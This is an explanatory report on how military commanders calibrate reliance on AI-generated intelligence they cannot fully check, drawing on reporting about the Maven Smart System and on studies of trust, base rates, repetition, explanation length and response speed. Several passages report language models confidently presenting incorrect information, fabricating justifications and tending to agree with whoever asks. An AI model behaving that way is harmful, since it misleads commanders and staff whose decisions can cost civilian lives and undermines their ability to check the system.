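# How military commanders decide how far to rely on AI-generated intelligence they cannot fully check

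## What AI-generated intelligence is and how it reaches a commander

AI-generated intelligence is information about an enemy, a place or a situation that software produces from collected data. Examples include a box around a vehicle in a drone video, a proposal to treat a building as a target, a ranking of such proposals, and a written summary of a day's reports. In this report, an item is one such output that someone may act on. Armed forces want AI-generated intelligence because their sensors collect far more data than their people can look at. Commanders who act on these items mostly have not seen the evidence behind them, so they have to decide how far to rely on them.

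A commander has authority over a force and is responsible for what it does. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) covers the operational level of war, one step below national strategy, where commanders coordinate several units, organize supply and generate targets for artillery. These commanders need to know where their own forces are and in what condition, what the enemy has and where, and how to avoid civilians.

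The intelligence staff supplies much of a commander's information about the enemy. Its officers and analysts collect reports, judge how far to believe each one, compare it with the others and present the result. They might report a probable air-defense battery, for example, based on a single source from six hours ago. The commander may then move troops, open fire, wait, or ask for another look. Commanders relied on other people's interpretation of evidence long before AI, but software now does part of that interpretation.

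### The path of one item

In an invented example, a drone films a truck under netting at the edge of a village. A computer-vision model, software that learns to recognize objects from labeled pictures, draws a box around the truck and labels it "missile launcher". An analyst may confirm or correct the label. The detection then becomes a point on a shared map, where software combines it with other data about the same spot, a step called fusion. The other data might be a radar track, an intercepted radio call and an informant's report from last week. A ranking algorithm ranks the truck against other candidates, and a language model, AI that generates text, writes two sentences about it for the morning summary. The staff reviews the entry and passes it on to the commander, who sees a symbol, a label, a priority and a few words.

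Information is lost at most of these steps. The label leaves out the netting and blur visible in the film, and the summary may omit the date of the informant's report. Provenance is the record of an item's sources, dates and processing steps. Without it, a commander cannot tell two independent sources from one source that entered the system twice.

The order of the steps varies, and the path can be much shorter. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes public demonstrations of the US military's main platform. A detection appears in a yellow box, and the user selects it, compares the aircraft or weapons available nearby, and orders a strike from the same screen. CSIS stresses that analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. But the design also reflects an old dispute between intelligence and operations.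 In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026, says that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, fought to bypass the intelligence side and deliver AI straight to operations. If operators can see detections directly, the intelligence staff reviews them only where that is the rule or the habit.

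### How each kind of output can be wrong

An image-detection algorithm can raise a false alarm, mislabel an object, or miss one entirely. Its labels can also be correct but too coarse to help. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson says that early in the project Microsoft, one of the companies involved, found finer categories too hard and settled for two, people and vehicles. The algorithms sometimes had as few as three pixels to go on, and they could not distinguish a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, as practiced drone screeners could. A correct "person" label does not show whether the person is a fighter or a child. Manson adds that this early case does not represent today's algorithms.

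Detectors also become less accurate when the surroundings change. Probasco and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. *The world this wiki*, an online digest, reports that Maven models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked against jungle instead of dust. It also puts Maven's errors in Ukraine, long after deployment there, at about ten incorrect detections per square kilometer. These numbers are secondhand and should be treated as rough. They are consistent with *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, which reports that in 2021–22 the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to two dozen for use in Ukraine.

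A detection is the easiest kind of output to check, because a trained person can open the frame and look at the object the model marked. This check only catches false detections. To find a launcher that the model missed, someone has to go through the footage as if there were no model.

A link or pattern joins several observations, such as the same truck at the same warehouse on four Mondays, or two phones that always move together. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's imagery agency, describes language models that absorb thousands of detections and identify patterns across time. The inference may be wrong even when every observation behind it is right, since trucks visit warehouses for ordinary reasons. The data may also be skewed. Sensors cover some roads and not others, and an enemy can stage movements for them to record; Probasco and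 colleagues list both sensor availability and deception as causes. Checking a pattern takes time because someone must open all the observations and then consider what else would explain them.

The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites *Washington Post* reporting that the American system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also cites *Guardian* reporting that the system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. A single target proposal may therefore contain claims that an object exists, that it is military, that its location is exact, that the information is current and that it matters more than the next target on the list. A person can compare coordinates with a recent picture, but a picture of the roof may not show what people now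 do inside a building. The ranking is even harder to check, because its merit depends on the commander's aims and because a reviewer would have to look near the bottom of the list to find any important targets the algorithm had ranked too low.

A language-model summary reads well whether or not it is accurate. Probasco and colleagues warn that these models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. If each sentence links to its source, a reader can catch a fabrication by opening the link. Omissions are harder to catch, because if a summary leaves out the one report that contradicts the rest, only someone who has read that report will notice. The volume of text is also large. US defense officials say their system processes about 6 million pages a day, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*.

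### Maven Smart System

Most of the public detail about such software concerns that one American platform. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to label drone imagery. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. "Maven" still refers to the whole program. The platform it produced, Maven Smart System, is a shared map that shows detections beside other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces. Manson compares it to Google Earth for war. Maven Smart System is the largest example on public record of a decision-support system, which is software that gathers and analyzes information and proposes options while a person decides.

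In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the defense budget. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Newsmax, describes his letter. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 in September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. A month later the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Not all of these users handle targets, since the Pentagon has extended the platform to supply, readiness and budget data. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry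 sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since.

The best-known figure for the system's output also comes from Manson's reporting. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models, and 5,000 a day with them, including Anthropic's Claude. "Process" most plausibly means that a candidate went through the software's steps and reached a state in which a person could act on it. It does not mean that a person examined the evidence, that the identification was right, or that anyone attacked the target.

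Other accounts of the same reporting disagree about what increased. CSIS cites an anonymous official who credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. *Point, click, destroy* goes further and says America can "identify and hit" 5,000 targets a day. By comparison, US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, but the total of 11,000 that Democracy Now! quotes for the 32nd day averages about 340 a day. The 5,000 figure is best read as a claim about how many targets the software can process, and neither it nor the strike count shows how many targets were wrong.

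Other armed forces are also adopting AI-generated intelligence, but less of this is publicly documented. Hendrix lists Gaza and Ukraine among the conflicts where AI systems have been used. Manson reports that US personnel passed some American output to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest" rather than targets, because Washington did not want to count as a party to the war. In one case, Ukrainian forces hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the tip. Probasco and colleagues note that China's army has invited proposals for software to model command decisions at battalion and company level, and that the Chinese firm StarSee markets a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System". Such tenders and advertisements are weak evidence of what units use.

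### The official account of the human role

Central Command also chose the phrase "points of interest" for its own operations in 2026. Its spokesperson, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI initially screens incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). He said that the tools do not make targeting decisions and that target selection follows a rigorous legal process involving commanders. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said in a video that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran during Operation Epic Fury*). Palantir likewise says that people select and approve the targets.

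These statements are about who decides. Only Hawkins's mention of verification concerns what the person looks at first, and he gave no figure for how much verification takes place. This matters because a person can approve an item with a click, without examining the evidence behind it. GZERO Media recounts Manson's example of an army artillery targeter who began as a skeptic, came around, and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little view of why the machine had flagged each target. He was in the process the whole time, so his account shows that the official description can be true while very little checking takes place, though it cannot show how common this is.

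### Trust, reliance and their failures

Researchers who study automation distinguish trust from reliance, though people often call both trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review of the subject, treats trust as an attitude, the belief that a system or person will perform as needed when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior of acting on the output, whatever one believes about it.

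A commander's trust in a detector does not always determine whether she relies on it. Suppose a battalion commander has used a detector for a month and found it right nearly every time. A supply convoy must leave in five minutes, but loading the latest detections for the two possible roads would take fifteen. She sends the convoy down the road that a patrol drove that morning. She has not relied on the detector, though she trusts it as much as she did yesterday. Lee and See recognize that people may lack the time to engage automation they trust, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Conversely, a colleague who thinks the detector is poor and has no patrol report may still choose the road where it shows no detections, because he has nothing else to go by.

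The goal is calibrated reliance, which rises and falls with how often the source is right in the conditions at hand. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution in trust, the attitude that corresponds to reliance. Calibration is the fit between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how well trust tracks changes in reliability. If a detector is right nine times in ten over desert and five times in ten over snow, an officer who calls it "pretty good" in both places has trust with poor resolution.

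Specificity is whether an officer trusts the right component at the right time. An officer may have good reason to trust the vehicle detections on a screen but not the text summary beside them. Confidence gained in summer should also be reassessed at the first snowfall. A single platform may make this harder. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, says that Maven Smart System replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, as ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports. Officers could judge each of those systems separately, but they are likely to judge components behind one interface as a group.

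Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or better than the alternative. Lee and See's nearest term is "disuse", and they give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefit. Choosing skeptical people may not cure automation bias. In one experiment they review, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures, while the others caught 18.7 percent.

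*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) raises two cautions that apply to all these terms. First, studies often measure trust and reliance the same way, for instance by counting how often people go along with the machine, so a finding about "trust" may be a finding about agreement. Second, calibration requires a known right answer. "Is this a truck?" has one, at least in principle, but "Which of these forty targets matters most?" and "What will the enemy do tomorrow?" may have none that anyone could score the software against. A commander who relies on the software for such questions cannot learn from its track record as he could with trucks.

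## Why a commander cannot check every item

Checking an item means examining the evidence behind it. A commander does not have time to do this for everything on her screen, and more time would only partly help. She cannot access some of the evidence, some is out of date by the time she opens it, and some questions have no evidence that could settle them.

### The time budget

Someone who made 1,000 decisions a day, working day and night, would have 86 seconds for each. At 5,000 items, the daily figure from Manson's reporting on Maven, they would have 17 seconds. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes some army leaders' hope that firing units will make 1,000 decisions in an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each of these decisions. If a team of 20 divided them evenly, each member would have 72 seconds per decision.

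A proper check means opening the film, finding the date of each report, comparing the location with a recent picture and considering what else the object could be. If that takes 20 minutes and the commander has two free hours a day, she can check 6 items. Twenty analysts who each spend an eight-hour shift only on checking would get through 480, a little under a tenth of the 5,000. Checking all 5,000 would take 209 analysts. The 20 minutes and the two hours are guesses, but a staff of 20 has a precedent. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, the army formation that developed Maven Smart System through a series of exercises, used a targeting cell of roughly 20 people to match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

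The answer changes if each check is smaller. An analyst might need ten seconds to confirm that a box in a video frame contains a vehicle, and at that rate two people could check all 5,000 items in a day. CSIS calls validating labels in Maven Smart System quick and straightforward, which fits a check of this size. But a ten-second look at a picture won't show whose vehicle it is, whether it is still there or who lives next door. Officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, but that review could be a quick look or a fuller check. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defense institute RUSI, describes the degree of human oversight in Iran as unclear.

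Far fewer items end in a strike than pass through the software. Terrill reports that US officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war, or about 500 a day. The average over the first month was about 340 a day. The 20 imagined analysts, with their 480 checks, could have covered nearly every target struck after the opening day if they had known in advance which candidates the commander would choose. They could not also have covered the thousands of detections, rankings and summaries that shaped her choice, including any options that dropped out before she saw them. The rule for choosing what to check therefore matters as much as the number of checks.

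A staff can do some of its checking before a war begins. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* reports that Israeli planners astonished their American counterparts by arriving with a "target bank" of thousands of Iranian targets. Analysts can work through such a bank over months, although a check made in January may be out of date by March.

Text is harder to keep up with than targets. If a person needs two minutes to read a page, reading the 6 million pages that Maven processes each day would take 25,000 people a full shift. Many of those pages are for routine work and don't need careful reading. A more practical problem is that a commander who wants to know what a summary left out has to have people redo the work it replaced. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool that gives its commander a summary of the previous 24 hours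 in about 15 seconds, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). The official who described the tool said the same work used to take hours for four to five people, though nobody has independently verified that saving.

### Why an accuracy figure does not show how far to believe a flag

A commander who cannot check most items will want to know how often they are right. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon's imagery agency, lists among Maven's achievements better accuracy, "to meet or exceed" human performance at detection, classification and tracking. Even if this is correct, it does not give the chance that a particular flag is right, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all the objects examined that really are military.

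Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 200 are military. It correctly flags 95 percent of the military objects, or 190, and misses the other 10. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,800 harmless objects, or 490. The commander receives 680 flags, of which only 190, or 28 percent, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are far more harmless objects than military ones.

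The table shows how the result changes with a better detector, and with the original detector in a place where most objects are hostile. All the numbers are invented.

| Setting | Military objects in 10,000 | Harmless objects wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside | 200 | 5% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Countryside, better detector | 200 | 1% | 190 | 98 | 66% |
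| Sea that civilian ships have left | 8,000 | 5% | 7,600 | 100 | 99% |

If *b* is the base rate (the share of all objects that are military), *d* the share of military objects that the detector finds and *f* the share of harmless objects that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). A manufacturer can measure *d* and *f* on a test set. But *b* depends on where the commander is fighting, and she usually does not know it, since she wants the detector partly to find out how many military objects are there.

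The detector in the first row classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly. Its maker could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate.

The sea example follows an argument that Manson heard in her reporting. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she describes the idea of declaring an area of ocean a war zone, giving commercial ships time to leave, and treating whatever remains as hostile. The argument is that errors would then matter less than in a city. The arithmetic supports this as long as the ships have left. If fishing boats stay, or the commander's own vessels enter the area, the base rate of hostile vessels falls, and the detector's output does not show the change.

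A successful campaign also lowers the base rate. If attacks destroy half of the 200 military objects in the countryside, the same detector makes 95 correct flags and still raises 490 false alarms, so the share of flags that are correct drops from 28 percent to 16 percent. An officer who learned on the first day how far to trust the flags would trust them too much by the end of the week.

Real detectors have performed in this range. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, Project Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Yet during a live raid, one algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A flag that is probably wrong can still be a good reason to look. In the countryside example, an object picked at random has a 2 percent chance of being military, compared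 with 28 percent for a flagged one. Analysts can therefore use flags to decide where to spend their time, but a flag alone is not enough for a commander to decide where to fire.

Other evidence can raise the share of correct flags before they reach the commander. If a second sensor had the same error rates but made its mistakes on different objects, 88 percent of the objects flagged by both would be military. The gain would be smaller if netting or bad weather caused both sensors to make the same mistakes. Without the second sensor, the analysts could check 480 of the 680 flags, and about 144 of the 200 left unexamined would be false alarms.

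### What more time would not fix

Commanders sometimes have to act on evidence they are not allowed to see. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Maven Smart System combines data of different classification levels, and Probasco notes that it can restrict what each user sees by role or clearance. Two officers looking at the same symbol can therefore have access to different amounts of the evidence behind it. The restriction protects sources and lets allies share a map, but an officer without the clearance cannot check the restricted evidence even with more time.

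Checking is harder for allies. The "points of interest" that American staff passed to Ukraine often consisted of an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location, according to Kraus, and on the busiest day there were 267 of them. A Ukrainian commander could send his own drone to look, but he could not use those details to examine the American evidence.

Checking some items also takes specialist skill. Synthetic aperture radar builds pictures from radar echoes and works through cloud, but a vehicle in such a picture may look like a cluster of bright specks. A commander without radar training can open the file but can't judge what it shows. She can ask a radar analyst, but then she is relying on the analyst's judgment rather than checking the item herself.

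Evidence also goes out of date, and the target may move while someone is checking it. If a drone filmed a launcher at six in the morning, a commander who studies the film carefully at noon becomes surer of where the launcher was at six. She needs another flight to find out where it is now. The Ukrainian strike that hit a missile launcher 18 minutes after the American tip would have come too late if someone had first spent 20 minutes checking the tip and the launcher had driven off in that time.

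A language model's output is also hard to check because the model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its conclusion, so the explanation is not a record of what caused the conclusion. Suppose a model assesses a warehouse as a weapons store and cites trucks that arrive at night. The trucks may be real, but the assessment may have depended on a phrase in an old report or on how someone worded the question. An analyst who had a week to confirm every truck would learn that the conclusion is defensible, which is useful. He would still not know what caused it, so he could not predict which other warehouses the model would get wrong.

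Some intelligence questions may have no answer to check against. In *From Reliability to Fit*, written for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle. An operator may be unsure at the time, but someone can in principle verify the identification and retrain the model if it was wrong. Probasco describes a case from the army's exercises in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this because they had a visible object to compare with the label.

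A commander cannot check an assessment of enemy intent this way. Suppose the software predicts an attack on the northern bridge within two days. The commander reinforces the bridge and no attack comes. The prediction may have been wrong, or the enemy may have seen the reinforcements and changed his mind. Pfaff points out that such assessments can still be disputed afterward, and that a plan can succeed even when the reasoning behind it was spurious. Probasco and colleagues call this irreducible uncertainty. They also cite research showing that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models have ever passed adequate validation.

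Pfaff concludes that for mysteries, commanders should ask whether the people and machines together understand the situation well enough to act and adapt, rather than whether a model is reliable. This is sensible advice about what to watch, but it depends on feedback from events, which may be scarce, as the quiet bridge shows. A commander can check the reports that an assessment of intent cites, but she cannot check the assessment itself the way she can check a truck.

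### Commanders could not check everything before either

A defender of these systems can reply that commanders depended on intelligence they could not fully check long before AI. Probasco and colleagues give the example of Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians. The oracle said that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked and lost his own empire. Modern generals relied on their staffs and did not read the raw intercepts themselves.

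The staffs did not examine everything either. CSIS reports that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Human analysis also failed. Kraus recalls the American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, in which Maven played no part.

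The reply is a sound objection to any rule that a commander must personally check everything, since no army has ever met such a rule. But it does not show that her position is unchanged. Producing an item used to take human work, so at least one person had usually looked at the evidence before a target reached the commander, and the number of analysts limited the number of items. Software removes that limit, and an item can now arrive with coordinates and a priority before anyone has examined the evidence for it.

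The number of targets has grown accordingly. A European general told The Economist that his side was moving from ten targets a day to 300 and hoped to reach 3,000. Strike totals are weaker evidence of AI's effect, because air forces have hit many targets without such software. Manson herself cautions in Hendrix that the 1,000 targets hit on the first day in Iran may not be due to AI.

The work has also become faster. A 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, quotes Admiral Cooper as saying that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. A former NATO general gave The Economist a similar estimate of two minutes for work that once took dozens of people tens of hours. Much of that time was drudgery, but the people doing the work also had many chances to notice that something was wrong.

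The best argument on the other side is that software could give analysts much more time to think by gathering data for them. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that before these tools people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it, according to CSIS. Taken literally, his figure means that the 2,000 people in the Iraq-war cell did the analysis of 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 that matched their performance and did no gathering would do the analysis of 20, a third as much. The calculation is crude, since Cukor was speaking loosely and many of the 2,000 were not analysts. But it shows how an army can automate data gathering and still put less human thought into each target, if commanders use the time saved to cut staff or pursue more targets.

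Finally, a commander can ask an analyst what he saw, which report he doubted and what would change his mind, and she can hear him hesitate. A detector gives her only a label and perhaps a score. A language model will answer every question, but each answer is newly generated text, and Manson warns in her interview with Bateman that these models tend to agree with the person asking. Analysts can also flatter their superiors or invent reasons afterward, but a commander who works with them for months learns which ones do. She has less chance to learn this about software that keeps changing. The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles, so an officer who used it for a year could have worked with four versions.

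## How quantity and speed change a commander's trust

A commander who cannot check most items still forms an opinion of them. She notices how many there are, how often the same claim comes up, how well the text reads and how fast it arrives. These cues are poor guides to whether an item is right, but experiments have found that most of them change what people believe.

Most participants in these experiments were civilians who did tasks such as predicting football matches or answering trivia questions. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the army research psychologist Michael Hay warns against assuming that civilian results carry over to the battlefield, because academic studies cannot reproduce extreme fatigue, sustained danger and life-and-death decisions. An officer may also be more careful than a paid volunteer, since she is trained and is accountable for the result. The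 experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of an effect than of how large it would be in a headquarters.

### More information raises confidence faster than accuracy

In a 1973 manuscript, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a test of eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predict the order in which horses will finish. Each handicapper looked at a list of 88 kinds of fact from a typical racing chart, such as the weight a horse will carry and its jockey's record. He picked the 5 he would most want, and then the 10, 20 and 40 he would want if he could have more. He then predicted the top five horses in each of 40 past races, with the names removed. He did this four times for each race, with 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts about each horse, and stated his confidence each time as a percentage.

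*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles Heuer wrote for the CIA, brought this experiment to intelligence analysts. Its chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?* (CIA, 1999) reports that the eight handicappers' average accuracy stayed the same however many facts they had. As they received more facts, three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three did not change, but all eight grew steadily more confident. Their confidence matched their accuracy when they had 5 facts and exceeded it when they had more.

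Eight people is a small sample, and because they went through the same races four times, some of the added confidence may have come from thinking about each race again. But other experiments found a similar pattern. The same chapter describes 32 clinical psychologists who read a case file in four parts and answered 25 questions about the person's character after each part. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy barely rose. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three more studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy. In one of them, according to The Health Care Blog (2011), experts in college football predicted the results of games. In a betting experiment with real money, reported in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans earned less when they knew the teams' names, yet they still believed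 the names helped them.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that people do not allow for how little of the extra information they can use. The CIA chapter gives evidence that experts also misjudge how much information they are using. In one experiment, stock analysts predicted the prices of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given each factor. In studies of this kind, a statistical model built from an expert's predictions always described the expert's method better than the expert's own explanation did. Experts typically relied on a few major factors but believed they had weighed many. A commander who has read 40 facts about a suspected headquarters may likewise feel that she has weighed all 40 when she based her decision on two.

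More information does sometimes help. In a 1986 experiment, people who estimated quantities as ranges became less overconfident when they had more information, because they widened their ranges and their estimates improved. The CIA chapter adds that contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence. It also distinguishes questions that have an agreed method, such as how ready a division is for combat, from questions such as what a government intends. More data improves an assessment of readiness if the method is sound. An assessment of intentions depends at least as much on the analyst's assumptions as on the data, and more data may only make her surer of those assumptions.

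A thousand more vehicle detections could therefore give a commander a better count of the enemy's trucks without improving her forecast of where they will go. According to the same chapter, analysts usually form a picture first and then select the pieces that fit it. Having more detections makes it easier to find some that fit.

### Repetition can look like corroboration

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a warehouse holds missiles. She then receives a report that is three times as likely to appear if the missiles are there as if they are not. Her estimate should rise to 43 percent. Three such reports from independent sources should raise it to 87 percent. But if all three reports repeat the same informant, her estimate should stay at 43 percent. She cannot tell which figure is right unless she can see where each report came from.

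American intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq is a well-documented example of this problem. The president received a short intelligence brief every day, and many dealt with Iraq's supposed weapons programs. The official commission that examined the failure in 2005 concluded that attention-grabbing headlines and repetition had given readers the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources. Some briefs attributed a claim to several sources without making clear that it rested mostly on one. Others used information from a source months after an official notice had identified him as a fabricator.

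The commission also said that readers' questions added to the repetition. When a senior official asked a follow-up question, the answer typically went out as another brief, which other officials read too. One person's interest in a subject could produce many reports on it, which made the subject look more important to everyone else.

The same thing could happen with a language model. If a commander asks it about the warehouse three days in a row, and her staff puts each answer in the morning summary, the other officers will read about it three times even though no sensor has collected new data on it. A single detection can also reach them as a symbol on the map, an entry in a target list and a sentence in a summary.

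The commission's findings are weaker evidence than an experiment because it saw only some of the briefs and inferred their effect from the documents, without measuring what readers believed. But the readers were real decision-makers with a great deal at stake, unlike the participants in most experiments on belief. The case also shows that repetition can mislead without AI. Software makes the problem more likely because it can restate the same report many times with almost no effort.

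### Longer text is more persuasive

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether the length of an explanation changes how far people believe it. They asked 179 people to each read 40 answers from language models and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, some with a short one, and others with only a statement of about nine words giving the model's confidence level.

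People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, a person would have rated the right one higher 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent of the time with none, a difference too small to matter. Guessing would produce 50 percent. The participants did pay attention to what the explanations said, since their confidence dropped when one opened with an admission of doubt.

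These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the explanations. When they had to answer multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. An experienced officer should do better on subjects she knows. She might catch a bad explanation about tank tactics but be no better than the participants at judging one about radar imagery. The language models in the study are also old, and newer ones are right more often. That would make people's confidence more justified on average, but it would not by itself make length a better sign of accuracy.

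Commanders need to know when a system will be right, and explanations may help less with this than people think. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how a language model would answer a follow-up question, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. The sample is small, but the handicapper study found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy.

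Showing people source material instead of an explanation does not stop them from being confident when they are wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared people who judged claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanations, or both. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence was above 0.6 even when their judgments were wrong. Those who saw retrieved passages were more confident than those who saw only an explanation, whether they were right or wrong.

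A document's length can also discourage people from reading it. The main American intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons in 2002 ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length. The 2005 commission thought its bulk suggested plentiful evidence and encouraged readers to rely on the summary at the front, which contained fewer caveats. A commander who receives a two-page summary with 300 linked sources could likewise be reassured by the links without opening any of them.

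### How people interpret a fast answer

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven experiments with 1,928 people. In one, 486 people imagined they were sales officers and rated forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm. Some forecasts were described as arriving quickly and others as arriving slowly.

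*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) later tested a language model with 240 people, who used it for writing or advice. The researchers delayed the start of each answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The table compares the results. All ratings are on seven-point scales, but the language-model study asked about thoughtfulness rather than accuracy.

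| Who or what answered | What people rated | Fast answer | Slow answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | Accuracy of a sales forecast | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | Accuracy of a sales forecast | 4.91 | 4.69 |
| Language model | Thoughtfulness of its answers | 5.76 (2 seconds) | 6.11 (20 seconds) |

People thought much better of a colleague who answered slowly, slightly worse of an algorithm that did, and slightly better of a language model that did. Efendić and colleagues explain the difference between the colleague and the algorithm by how hard people think the task is. People took a slow answer as a sign of effort from either one, but most considered forecasting hard for a person and easy for an algorithm, so they gave the algorithm no credit. In two smaller experiments, the researchers told people that some forecasts were very difficult because only one or two pieces of information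 were available. For these forecasts, people rated slow answers as more accurate than fast ones, whether they came from a person or an algorithm.

The same explanation could apply to the language model, if people think writing and giving advice are hard for a machine. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, about 31 percent said they took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. But the delay did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the information or how they used the assistant.

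Speed can also change what people do. Efendić and colleagues showed 200 people an algorithm's forecasts for 12 upcoming football matches in England. Each person chose three forecasts and earned a small bonus for every correct one. The researchers had randomly assigned response times of roughly one to three seconds or 11 to 13 seconds, so speed was no guide to accuracy. Yet participants chose fast forecasts 63.5 percent of the time. The figure was 67.6 percent among Americans and 59.3 percent among British participants, who knew the league better. This suggests that people rely more on speed when they know less about the subject, which is also when a commander most needs the software.

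It would follow that a commander sees nothing odd in a detector that labels a truck instantly, but may find an instant assessment of enemy intent shallow. Nobody has shown this in a headquarters. Participants in the language-model experiment were under no time pressure, as Wen Yin, one of its researchers, told Washington Square News (2026). A commander with four minutes to decide may welcome a fast answer because she can use it. Yin's co-author Felicia Tan also told the newspaper that a designer could make a model appear more powerful than it is simply by slowing it down.

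### A short deadline prevents doubt

A deadline, by contrast, limits what a person can find out. Suppose it takes 40 seconds to open an item's source and notice that the picture is a week old. An officer who has only 17 seconds for each item will never find an old picture, however skeptical she is. Because she finds none, she can't learn how common they are and has no reason to become more skeptical. According to GZERO Media, Manson sees a similar problem in the American targeting process, where speed is quietly eroding the ability to verify or cross-check.

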